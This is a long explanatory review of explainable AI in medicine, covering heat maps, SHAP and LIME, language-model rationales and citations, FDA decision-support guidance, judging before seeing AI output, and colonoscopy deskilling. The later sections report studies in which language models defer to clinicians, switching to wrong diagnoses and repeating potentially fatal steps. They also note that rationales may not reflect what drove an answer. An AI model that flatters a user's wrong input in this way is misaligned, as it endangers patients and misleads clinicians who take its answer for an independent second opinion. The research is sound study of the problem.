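Hildt notes that a person can read some models directly, such as a small decision tree, but a complex network needs a second method to produce an approximate explanation afterwards. Researchers call this a post hoc explanation, and most of the dispute in medicine is about whether such explanations are useful.

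### Where the explanations come from

A heat map, or saliency map, colours the parts of an image that most influenced the output. The most common method, Grad-CAM, works backwards through the network and calculates how strongly the output depends on the network's response to each region. According to Rainey and colleagues, who showed such maps to radiographers, the maps are meant to let the clinician see whether the output relates to the appropriate area of the image or to one she considers inconsequential.

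A saliency map, or heat map, shows where in an image the network responded but not what it responded to. A bright patch over the lung could reflect an infection, a rib or a tube. The location may also be wrong. *Deep learning saliency maps do not accurately highlight diagnostically relevant regions* (2021) found that the mapping method Grad-CAM performed poorly at locating ten kinds of abnormality on chest X-rays, and Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* reports that heat maps consistently did worse than radiologists at locating disease.

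Those comparisons measure whether the map highlights the disease, not whether it faithfully shows what the network responded to. If the network responded to the wrong part of the X-ray, a faithful map should miss the disease. A clinician who sees a misplaced patch therefore can't tell whether the fault lies in the network or the map. According to *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, heat maps can highlight surgical staples, pen marks and scanner artefacts that happened to accompany disease in the training images. This is useful if the clinician recognises the staple as a problem, but much less so if the pen mark surrounds the mole she is worried about, because the map then looks right.

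Lists of influential variables often come from the methods LIME and SHAP. LIME makes many slightly altered versions of the patient's data, records how the output changes, and fits a simple formula that imitates the model for similar patients. The list describes this formula, which only approximates the model. Hildt discusses a study by Shad and colleagues, who trained three networks to grade Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. All three were more than 82% accurate, but LIME highlighted partly different brain regions for each. LIME wasn't necessarily wrong, since the networks may have used different regions, but a neurologist could get a different explanation for the same patient depending on which network the hospital bought.

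SHAP starts from typical values, adds the patient's actual values one at a time in every possible order, and averages the change that each one makes. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a program raises a sepsis alert for a patient with high lactate and low blood pressure. If the program requires both abnormalities, whichever value SHAP adds second triggers the alert, so on average each gets half the credit. If the program requires only one, whichever value SHAP adds first triggers the alert, and each again gets half. The clinician therefore sees the same explanation in both cases. If the lactate result came from a spoiled sample, correcting it would cancel the first program's alert but not the second's, and the clinician can't tell from the explanation which program she has.

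Clinicians may also misread the list. *A Proposed Participatory Framework for Explainable AI in mHealth* points out that developers designed these methods mainly for technical audiences, and *To explain or not to explain?* warns that clinicians may mistake a correlation for a cause. A variable near the top of the list affected the score but did not necessarily cause the patient's illness.

A language model's rationale is easier to read, but this can lead doctors to trust it too readily. If the model gives the diagnosis before the reasons, the reasons cannot have produced the diagnosis. If it writes the reasons first, an approach called chain of thought, they can influence the diagnosis because they become part of the text the model generates it from. Even then, something else in the prompt may determine the diagnosis without appearing in the reasons. It is worth checking the rationale for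 false statements about the patient, but a rationale with none can still end in the wrong diagnosis. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people given long written explanations tend to believe the plausible ones without examining their accuracy or logic.

Systems that cite sources usually search a library before they answer, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) describes one for dermatology, called CORA. One language model plans the search and retrieves 50 candidate passages from clinical guidelines and a textbook. If it judges them insufficient, it rewords the query and searches again, for up to three rounds. A ranking program picks the best ten passages, and a second language model receives them along with the question. This second model is instructed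 to answer only from the passages and to list the numbers of those it used.

The second model also generates that list, so it could produce an answer from patterns in its training data and then list a passage that merely concerns the same disease. Chanda and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the medical citations language models produce often fail to support the claims they accompany, and sometimes contradict them. But unlike the other explanations, a cited passage exists outside the model, so a doctor can read it and decide whether it supports the answer without knowing how the model reached that answer.

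### Heat maps that showed the fault

Heat maps should be most useful when a system has relied on something plainly irrelevant and the map shows it. Jabbour and colleagues created this situation in a randomised experiment (JAMA, 2023). They asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused a patient's respiratory failure. The clinicians had each patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. Each clinician assessed two patients without AI and six with it, and about half of the clinicians also saw heat maps.

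The predictions came from a reasonably accurate model for three of the six patients and from one that the researchers had deliberately biased for the other three. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that Jabbour and colleagues trained to predict age but presented as a predictor of pneumonia. This model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, and its heat maps highlighted features well outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

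AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives the resulting accuracy:

| AI prediction | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Without any AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The biased predictions lowered their accuracy by about 11 points. Adding the heat maps raised it by about two points, a difference that was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2 points). The maps may have helped somewhat, but even a gain of 7.2 points would fall well short of the roughly 11 points lost.

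Accuracy fell less with heat maps than without them, so this experiment doesn't support the argument that transparency can be counterproductive, although *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the fall with heat maps as part of that argument. The experiment does show that clinicians can fail to use evidence of an error that is on the screen. A bright patch on a collarbone is a warning only to someone who knows that it shows what drove the prediction and that bones can reveal age. AuntMinnieEurope reports that two-thirds of the participants did not know that AI could be biased with respect to patients' demographics, so many of them had no reason to look for this kind of mistake.

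Other experiments have found that heat maps add little beyond the AI's prediction. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw heat maps. The last increase was not significant, and it could have come from another look at the scan, because the three stages followed one another. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias, so the evidence is weak both for and against such explanations.

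Written explanations can raise average accuracy without helping people catch errors. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations increased the share of correct advice that participants followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The effect of explanations on how often participants followed advice did not differ detectably between correct and wrong advice, as would be expected if explanations made all the advice more persuasive.

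Doctors' opinions of explanations don't show whether explanations help them catch errors either. Wagner and Schlippe surveyed 33 physicians for *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), and 88% agreed that it was important for AI to explain a diagnosis. They gave the highest ratings to a box drawn around the finding together with a written report. But across the explanation methods in the survey, half of the participants trusted false diagnoses.

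### Citations that seemed to support a wrong answer

The CORA study tested whether doctors do better with sources they can read. The participants were 46 physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries, 20 of whom had at least ten years' experience after residency. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. The physicians first answered each question alone. They then saw CORA's answer with the cited passages, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and decided whether to keep or change their own. Nobody told them that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

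Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

The gain came entirely from the questions CORA got right. The published counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The physicians had been right on their own in 48 of those, and their final answer was still right in 31 of the 48. Their overall resistance to wrong advice was therefore 64.6%, and their overall uptake of correct advice was 64.3%. Both figures changed sharply when Chanda and colleagues separated the decisions by whether the physician thought at least one citation supported CORA's answer.

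| Physician's view of the citations | Uptake of correct advice | Resistance to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 decisions when a citation seemed to support a wrong one, and in 2 of 25 when no citation did.

Switching to CORA's answer when a citation seemed supportive was reasonable, not simply careless. Among the decisions in which either CORA or the physician was right, but not both, CORA was right in 121 of the 144 with a seemingly supportive citation. Switching in all such cases, however, means accepting CORA's remaining errors. Without a supportive citation, the physicians rarely switched, although CORA was still right in 50 of 75 decisions. This reluctance produced the 92% resistance, but it also led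 them to turn down 33 correct answers. The physicians were using the citations as a rule for when to trust CORA, and the rule made them trust it too readily when a citation seemed supportive and too little when none did.

Among the 192 questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right more often when the majority found at least one supportive citation (92.9%) than when they did not (65.8%). But based on the published counts, physicians also found a supportive citation in 46 of the 92 decisions in which CORA was wrong. A doctor who checked only the answers whose citations looked weak would have left half of those errors unexamined.

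These results come from only 23 and 25 decisions, so one different decision would change a resistance figure by about four percentage points. The 95% confidence intervals run from 17.2% to 52.6% with apparent support and from 79.2% to 100% without it. They don't overlap, so the difference is very probably real, but its size is uncertain.

It is also uncertain whether the citations caused the difference. Chanda and colleagues write that resistance "fell" from 92% to 34.8%, but the two figures come from different sets of decisions, and the researchers did not vary how convincing the citations were. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who already doubted her own answer may have read the passage more charitably, in which case her doubt would explain both the rating and the switch. No group saw CORA's answers without citations, so the study can't show whether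 citations led physicians to resist more or fewer of the wrong answers. It also can't separate CORA's help from the benefit of thinking again.

Chanda and colleagues reason that no source could truly have supported an incorrect answer. But the questions came mostly from existing examination banks, and a current guideline might well support an answer that an old key marks as wrong. With only 23 decisions in the crucial group, a few such questions would affect the result.

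On the other hand, the physicians worked in unusually good conditions for checking. They had to judge every passage before they could continue, and the relevant sentences were already highlighted. The researchers also used only the questions for which CORA's search had found evidence it classed as sufficient, which were fewer than half of the original set. A doctor in a clinic can skip the sources. The study also withheld where each passage came from, whereas a doctor in a clinic would see when one came from a respected guideline, which could make a wrong answer even more convincing.

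The harmful cases most likely occurred because a passage can be about the right disease or drug without establishing the answer. Chanda and colleagues suggest that systems should indicate whether a source proves an answer or only matches its subject, and should warn users when the search found little. A doctor could apply the same test by asking whether the passage favors one of the two diagnoses she is considering. If it fits both, it gives her no reason to change her mind.

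### Whether explanations are worth having

In The Lancet Digital Health in 2021, Ghassemi and colleagues made the best-known case against relying on explanations. They argued that current methods may help describe how a model behaves in general but are unlikely to justify an individual decision, and that thorough validation offers better protection. Even the brightest part of a heat map contains both relevant and irrelevant information, so the clinician has to guess which the model used. People tend to assume the model used whatever they would have used themselves.

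Babic and colleagues made a similar argument in Science that year. According to HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, they called the result of post hoc explanation "ersatz understanding", because users think they understand a system that is as opaque as before. If they are right, an explanation could be worse than none, since a clinician who knows she doesn't understand the output has a reason to be careful. There is some evidence for this. Chanda and colleagues cite a study in which heat maps made radiologists defer faster to both correct and incorrect diagnoses, and another in which citations increased people's trust in an answer even when the researchers had picked the citations at random.

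*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* replies that explanations can be useful without being faithful. Human experts also give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgement, and their colleagues still find those reasons helpful. The article accepts that post hoc explanations can't reliably reveal when a system depends on a spurious correlation, but claims that they can still help users distinguish correct outputs from incorrect ones.

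The main evidence is an experiment by Senoner and colleagues, *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*. Radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays with the help of AI, and some of them also saw heat maps. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 83.8% with heat maps and 79.1% without. The disease detection rate was 90.4% in both groups, so the heat maps did not help radiologists find more lesions. If that rate is the same as sensitivity, specificity was about 77% with heat maps and 68% without, and the entire gain came from dismissing more false alarms in healthy patients.

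This fits with how a radiologist would use such a map. She can inspect a marked spot without knowing whether the map is faithful, because she can see on the X-ray whether there is a lesion. If the software misses a lesion, the map can't be expected to mark it. The maps of Jabbour's biased models were harder to use because a highlighted collarbone contains no evidence for or against pneumonia. To benefit, the clinician had to conclude that the model was unreliable and discard its prediction, a much less familiar task than inspecting a spot on an X-ray.

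A written rationale is likewise most useful when it cites a specific fact that the doctor can look up or test. If it mentions an overlooked symptom, it could help even if its conclusion is wrong. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, a study of laypeople reading radiology reports, found something similar. When both the reader and the AI had got a case wrong, readers moved towards the correct answer after seeing the AI's explanation for its wrong answer.

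*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025), the preprint of the article defending them, cites work by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations also reduced over-reliance in some settings. Strong and colleagues describe a study in which explanations improved a combined measure of how well clinicians accepted correct recommendations and rejected wrong ones. Like the other averages, this measure can rise just because clinicians accept more correct recommendations, even if they don't reject more wrong ones. Strong and colleagues also found that users sometimes over-relied on the AI when they considered an explanation highly reassuring or were short of time.

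The effect of an explanation depends on its type and on who reads it. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) summarises two experiments. Prinster and colleagues found that radiologists were more accurate with explanations that marked features of the image in front of them than with explanations based on typical examples. Gaube and colleagues found that less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations, while experts did not benefit significantly. But *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes dermatology experiments by Xu and colleagues in which explanations from a language model led laypeople to follow wrong advice more often, while experienced physicians were more resilient. These findings are compatible, because people who know less can learn more from an explanation of correct advice but are also less equipped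 to reject an explanation of wrong advice.

An explanation's faithfulness therefore matters less for catching errors than critics suggest, provided the explanation leads to something the clinician can verify quickly. When it doesn't, there is little evidence that the explanation helps her reject a wrong output, and some evidence that it makes the output more persuasive.

### The US rule on independent review

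Since 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act has excluded certain decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device, and so from the FDA's oversight of devices, on the assumption that health professionals can check it for themselves. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, explains the four criteria for this exclusion. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as an electrocardiogram, must work with medical information of the kind found in records and guidelines, and must support a health professional's decision rather than direct it. The fourth criterion is that the professional must be able to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

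Under the first criterion, software that produces heat maps from scans can never be exempt, however good the maps are. The fourth excludes urgent decisions, because the professional would probably not have time to review anything. In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation for the FDA, Faruq and Deoras (2026) give a sepsis alarm as an example of software that remains a device. The independent review rule therefore matters most for non-urgent recommendations based on text and records. A system like CORA, which takes a written question and cites guidelines, could plausibly seek the exemption.

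The FDA recommends four sets of disclosures for satisfying the fourth criterion, though the guidance is not binding and developers may satisfy it in other ways. The disclosures help detect different errors.

| What the FDA recommends disclosing | What it could reveal about a single case |
|---|---|
| The software's purpose, intended users and intended patients | The patient is not one the software was meant for |
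| The required inputs, how to obtain them and what quality they need | Somebody entered the wrong kind of value |
| In plain language, the general method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies | The patient belongs to a group in which performance is poor or unknown |
| Relevant facts about this patient, and what is missing, corrupted or unexpected in the data | The recommendation rests on incomplete or faulty data |

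How much further a clinician can get depends on the software. In one of the FDA's examples, the software lists treatments for kidney failure by applying practice guidelines and shows how the patient's details match the guidelines' criteria. A doctor can retrace every step and find a misapplied rule, so this software isn't opaque, and the fourth criterion suits it well. In another example, the software ranks cancer drugs by results in clinical studies and identifies the studies closest to the patient's case. The doctor can read those studies and decide whether they apply, although the CORA results suggest she may not always notice when they don't.

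The guidance also describes software that fails the criterion because of what its developer leaves out. The software recommends follow-up after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The developer doesn't adequately disclose which information the algorithm takes from the record, how the development and validation data differed, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. The FDA concludes that a professional can't independently review the basis for the recommendation, so the software is a device.

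If the developer supplied all of that, a doctor could notice that the algorithm had used an outdated report, or that the ten sites had few patients like hers. If the data were correct and the patient was typical, she would have validation results from other patients and a list of influential variables. As the sepsis example showed, she couldn't tell from such a list what rule the program had applied. She could find an error only by working out the right follow-up herself from the same record, and the disclosures would help mainly by telling her what to look at. The guidance accepts "AI techniques" as a description of the general method and applies the same recommendations however complex the software is, so an opaque system could conceivably meet them and still give a wrong recommendation that nobody could identify from the disclosures.

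A product that fails the fourth criterion remains under the FDA's oversight as a device, while an exempt product depends more heavily on the professional who reviews its output. The FDA says developers may sometimes need usability testing to establish whether they have met the criterion. Including recommendations known to be wrong and counting how many the professionals reject would be a better test than asking users whether they understood the explanation, given how many of the physicians in Wagner and Schlippe's study trusted false diagnoses.

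## Forming a judgement before seeing the AI's answer

A clinician who checks an AI's answer against its heat maps or citations is using material that the AI supplied. If she works out her own answer before seeing the AI's, she has something independent to check it against. Researchers use this procedure to measure how much people rely on AI, and a hospital can use it to catch errors.

In a hypothetical case, a 60-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department short of breath.

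1. The doctor takes the history, examines the patient and looks at the test results. The software keeps the AI's output hidden.
2. She records a first judgement: probably heart failure, with an ultrasound scan of the heart as the next step. The software locks the entry.
3. The AI's output appears. It puts a blood clot in the lungs first and heart failure third.
4. She compares the answers and looks for a fact that would separate them. She goes back to the patient, checks her legs for the first time and finds that one calf is swollen, which suggests a clot.
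5. She orders a scan of the lung arteries instead, and records the swollen calf as her reason for changing the plan.

The reason the doctor writes down in the last step should be a fact about the patient. If she can write only that the AI suggested a clot, she is relying on the software's track record rather than checking this output.

The order matters because of anchoring, the tendency for a judgement to stay close to the first answer a person considers. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974. A doctor who reads the AI's suggestion of "clot in the lungs" before examining the patient is likely to look for signs of a clot and give less weight to everything else. If she writes down her own answer first, she has weighed the evidence at least once without the AI's suggestion. She can still anchor on her own answer and reject a correct suggestion because of it.

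The written answer also shows where she and the AI disagree. In the earlier constructed example of 100 X-rays, the radiologist's first judgement differed from the software's output on 35. By re-examining only those 35, she would come across ten of the software's 15 errors. Without a record of her first judgements, nobody would know which X-rays to re-examine.

Clinicians who answer before seeing the AI's answer don't always settle a disagreement with it correctly. The physicians who used CORA, the dermatology system, often gave up a correct answer when a citation seemed to support a wrong one, while the radiographers mostly kept theirs. Neither experiment had a comparison group that received the same wrong advice without answering first, so it is unclear how much answering first helped. Sánchez's model of good reliance includes forming hypotheses before consulting the AI, but Sánchez presents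 the model as a conceptual framework whose effects nobody has estimated.

### AI first, alongside or after

Some software gives its answer before the clinician looks at the case. This suits urgent work, such as moving scans with a suspected bleed to the top of a queue, but it exposes her to anchoring from the start. Other software shows its output alongside the case, as in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. The clinician can then study the image before she looks at the suggestion, but nobody can tell whether she did. Any disagreement between her initial judgement and the output is documented only if she records that judgement before the output appears.

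Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, cite two earlier studies relevant to the choice. In *Who goes first?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues found an anchoring effect when radiologists saw the AI's findings before making their own assessment. In *To trust or to think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported that cognitive forcing functions, which make people think before they can accept an output, can reduce overreliance on AI. Asking people for their own answer first is one such function.

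Everett and colleagues then compared two orders of working with an AI on a diagnosis. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case and produce a table combining its diagnoses with the doctor's, showing where they agreed and the evidence for and against each diagnosis. Seventy American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour for up to six written cases, the same ones that Goh and colleagues had used.

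In the AI-first group, 27 physicians read GPT-4's analysis before answering. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians first answered using conventional resources such as PubMed or Google. They then pasted the case and their answers into the system, read its analysis, and kept or revised their answers. The physicians who scored the answers did not know which group each came from.

| Answers | Average score |
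|---|---|
| AI-second group, before seeing the AI's analysis | 75% |
| AI-second group, final answers | 82% |
| AI-first group, final answers | 85% |
| GPT-4 alone | 87% to 90%, depending on the summary figure |

No group worked without AI throughout, so the 75% comes from the AI-second group's first answers. Some of the rise to 82% could therefore be due to seeing the case a second time.

The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and Everett and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a ten-point difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9% better (1.1% to 16%).

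This result is weak evidence against judging first, because GPT-4 did so well on these cases that a physician who stayed close to its answers would have scored highly. Anchoring on the AI's answer does harm when that answer is wrong, but Everett and colleagues planted no errors, and their averages don't separate out the cases that GPT-4 got wrong. The groups also differed in more than the order, because the combined table appeared automatically in the AI-second group and only on request in the AI-first group.

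Comparing the AI-second group's answers from before and after seeing the AI's answer also reveals harm. On the diagnosis and next steps, which were worth four points, scores rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12, nearly always by one point. The AI-first physicians may have lost points in the same way, but they recorded no first judgement, so nobody can count any losses.

Physicians in the AI-first group could still catch errors by checking the output against the case. One noticed that GPT-4 had reported a fever when the patient's recorded temperature was 99.6 °F, below the usual threshold of 100.4 °F.

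### When the AI has read the clinician's answer

A physician's answer can also influence the AI's analysis. The AI-second physicians pasted their answers into the system, and these seem to have affected GPT-4's analysis even though it was instructed to analyse the case before considering them. Everett and colleagues compared GPT-4's diagnoses with the physicians' first answers in 29 cases from each group. GPT-4's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of the AI-second cases, but in only 3% of the AI-first cases, where GPT-4 had seen no physician's answer.

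If the AI took a doctor's own diagnosis from her, finding it in the AI's list is not evidence that she is right, though she will naturally take it as confirmation.

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in 21 configurations of eight language models. It used 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and ran each one 20 times per condition. The models received the case alone, the case with an expert's diagnoses and next steps, or the case with misleading input. The misleading input left out the correct diagnosis and included next steps that an inexperienced doctor might plausibly take, some of them dangerous. As in the trial, the models were instructed to give an independent analysis.

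Expert input raised the rate at which the models listed the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Much of this gain could be copying, because the expert's list contained the answer. Misleading input lowered the rate by an average of 5.4 points, but the effect varied widely between models. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's barely fell.

The models' repetition of dangerous steps is more worrying than the lost diagnoses. Clinicians rated how much harm each misleading step could do. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the potentially fatal steps in at least one of the 20 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro, at its high reasoning setting, repeated 11.1%. A doctor who proposes a harmful step could therefore see the model repeat it in what looks like a second opinion.

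Lopez and colleagues also tested whether models change their diagnosis when a clinician disagrees. A scripted clinician argued for the correct diagnosis when the model had chosen a wrong one, and for a plausible wrong diagnosis when the model was right. GPT-4o switched to the clinician's diagnosis 100% of the time when the clinician was right and 97% of the time when the clinician was wrong, so persuading it gives a doctor almost no evidence of being right. The GPT-5 versions with reasoning switched about 27% of the time when the clinician was right and about 6% when the clinician was wrong. They rejected most good corrections, but when they did switch, it was at least some evidence that the clinician was right.

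The clinicians in these tests were scripted and their input was short and polished, so real conversations could go differently. But GPT-4o also repeated diagnoses from real physicians. When Lopez and colleagues gave it physicians' answers from the trial by Everett and colleagues, the share of runs in which its list had at least three diagnoses in common with the physician's rose from 8.3% to 79.4%. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and they differed so much that a hospital would have to test the one it uses.

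One remedy is for the clinician to tell the model she is unsure. When Lopez and colleagues told three models that the clinician was not confident in her reasoning, misleading input no longer made the models list the correct diagnosis less often, and expert input still helped. Potentially fatal steps were harder to suppress. GPT-5 repeated 40.7% of them without a warning, and between 37.0% and 51.9% with the various warnings Lopez and colleagues tried.

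For models that readily defer to the user, Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the AI's analysis before entering any human reasoning. This keeps the doctor's view from influencing the model, but she may anchor on the model's answer if she hasn't yet made up her mind. The doctor would do better to write her answer where the model can't read it and give the model only the case. Some physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues broke the rules by pasting in the case without their answers, and they probably got a more independent second opinion as a result.

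Even the case description may reveal the doctor's view. If she writes it herself, she may include the findings that fit her diagnosis and leave out some that don't. Software that reads only a scan doesn't have this problem.

### The skill behind the first judgement

A first judgement exposes only the AI errors that the clinician doesn't make herself. Thinking first may help with haste or anchoring, but it can't supply missing knowledge. Sánchez notes that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failures about as much as cognitive biases do. If regular use of AI erodes clinicians' skill, this check will get weaker the longer a hospital uses the software.

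The main evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection AI in late 2021. The centres switched the AI on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

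In examinations without AI, the detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) in the three months before AI was introduced to 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after. This drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance.

But the study was observational and compared two periods, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The median age of patients examined without AI fell from 62 to 59, and adenomas are much more common in older people. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age, but only by dividing patients into two groups, under 60 and 60 or over.

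Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks differences between the patients probably still affected the result. She also notes that the study didn't report how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which is when they inspect the bowel. Doctors with nearly twice as many examinations to do may well have hurried. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), likewise warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

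Another result from the study supports these doubts. With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations. This is also below the 28.4% they found before they had the AI, although the difference could be chance. If the AI helps at all, the rate should have gone up. Either the doctors lost enough skill to cancel out its benefit, or something else, such as younger patients or hurried examinations, lowered the rates both with and without the AI. In a published reply to critics, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called their work hypothesis-generating.

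Later studies have not confirmed the loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that is easier to collect than adenoma detection but less well validated.

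| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. For the experienced doctors, who are the better comparison with the Polish study, the odds ratio was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), so a moderate loss of skill is still possible.

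Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. The doctors in their study had stopped using AI by the last phase, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. A clinician who records her first judgement is more like the Polish doctors, because she will see the AI's output a moment later and use it again with the next patient.

A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues also followed doctors who worked both with and without AI, this time for three years, and found no decline in their detection without it. *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the researchers' response to questions about that study, reports no evidence of lost skill but advises caution. Pedersen and colleagues note that doctors may also improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss. Loss of skill is a reasonable worry, but the evidence for it in colonoscopy is weak.

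van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, argue that some change in skills is normal. When a tool reliably takes over a task, people practise it less and turn their attention to other things. This becomes unsafe if nobody can do the task when the tool fails or misleads. They recommend regular periods of work with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well clinicians do with and without it. Recording a first judgement on every case would also give clinicians unaided practice, which might help to preserve their skill, though none of these studies tested this.

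### Time, token answers and continuous alerts

Judging first takes longer. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI-second physicians averaged 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 in the AI-first group. Six of the AI-second physicians did not follow the instructions on at least one case, and without them the average was 723 seconds, about a minute and a half more than in the AI-first group. That extra time is easy to justify for a difficult diagnosis. It would be harder to justify in breast screening, where eight seconds spent recording a first judgement would cancel all the time that AI saved the two radiologists in the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues.

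Clinicians under time pressure may also be tempted to record a token judgement. A radiologist could enter "normal" after a glance, open the AI's output and only then look at the image properly. Nearly everyone who attends screening is healthy, so her entries would almost always be right, and their accuracy alone would not reveal what she was doing. Even a conscientious reader may look less carefully when she expects help. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors were worse at detecting cancer on mammograms when they expected AI support.

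Hospitals can discourage token answers by asking for something specific, such as the location of a finding or a leading diagnosis with one alternative. The software can also record how long the case was open before the clinician entered her judgement. A less burdensome approach is to require a first judgement only where a mistake would be serious and the clinician has enough evidence to form one. Those entries are also worth keeping for later audit.

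Some software gives the doctor no chance to form a judgement first. In colonoscopy, the AI marks suspected polyps on the live video, so the doctor may see a mark before she has noticed the polyp. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when the AI was on, possibly because they were partly waiting for the marks.

A sepsis alarm runs in the background, and a nurse or doctor often assesses a patient because it has gone off. By then she already knows the AI's answer. To judge first, she would have to keep assessing every patient on the ward, which is the work the alarm was meant to save. When software moves suspicious scans up a radiologist's list, she can also guess from a scan's position what the AI found. In such cases, sessions with the AI switched off can show how well clinicians work without it, but not whether a particular alert is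 wrong.

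## Second readers and the settling of disagreements

A doctor who records her own judgement before seeing the AI's can catch only the errors that she doesn't make herself. A second read, in which another person or system interprets the same case, can catch some of the rest. Breast screening programmes have used second reads since before they had AI, so they have good records of how often two readers disagree and which of them turns out to be right. Several programmes now use AI for one of the two readings or have added it as a third.

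### Double reading in breast screening

In double reading, two radiologists each look at a woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests. The readings are independent, or blinded, if neither radiologist knows the other's decision. A radiologist who knows the other's decision may anchor on it, as she might on an AI's answer. European guidelines suggest double reading but don't specify whether it should be independent, according to *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022).

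When the readers disagree, somebody has to settle the case. In Norway, the two radiologists discuss every examination that either of them scored as anything other than normal, and they consult a third if they can't agree. *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms* describes the Australian system, in which a highly experienced third reader decides. Without arbitration or a consensus discussion, a programme would have to recall every woman either reader suspected of having cancer. It would find more cancers but also recall many more healthy women.

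Martiniussen and colleagues analysed two radiologists' independent readings of mammograms from 487,118 Norwegian women and followed the women for two years. Screening found 3,024 cancers, and in 697 of these (23%) one of the two radiologists had scored the mammogram as normal. If only one of the two, picked at random, had read each mammogram, screening would have missed about half of the 697, or roughly one in nine of all the cancers it found.

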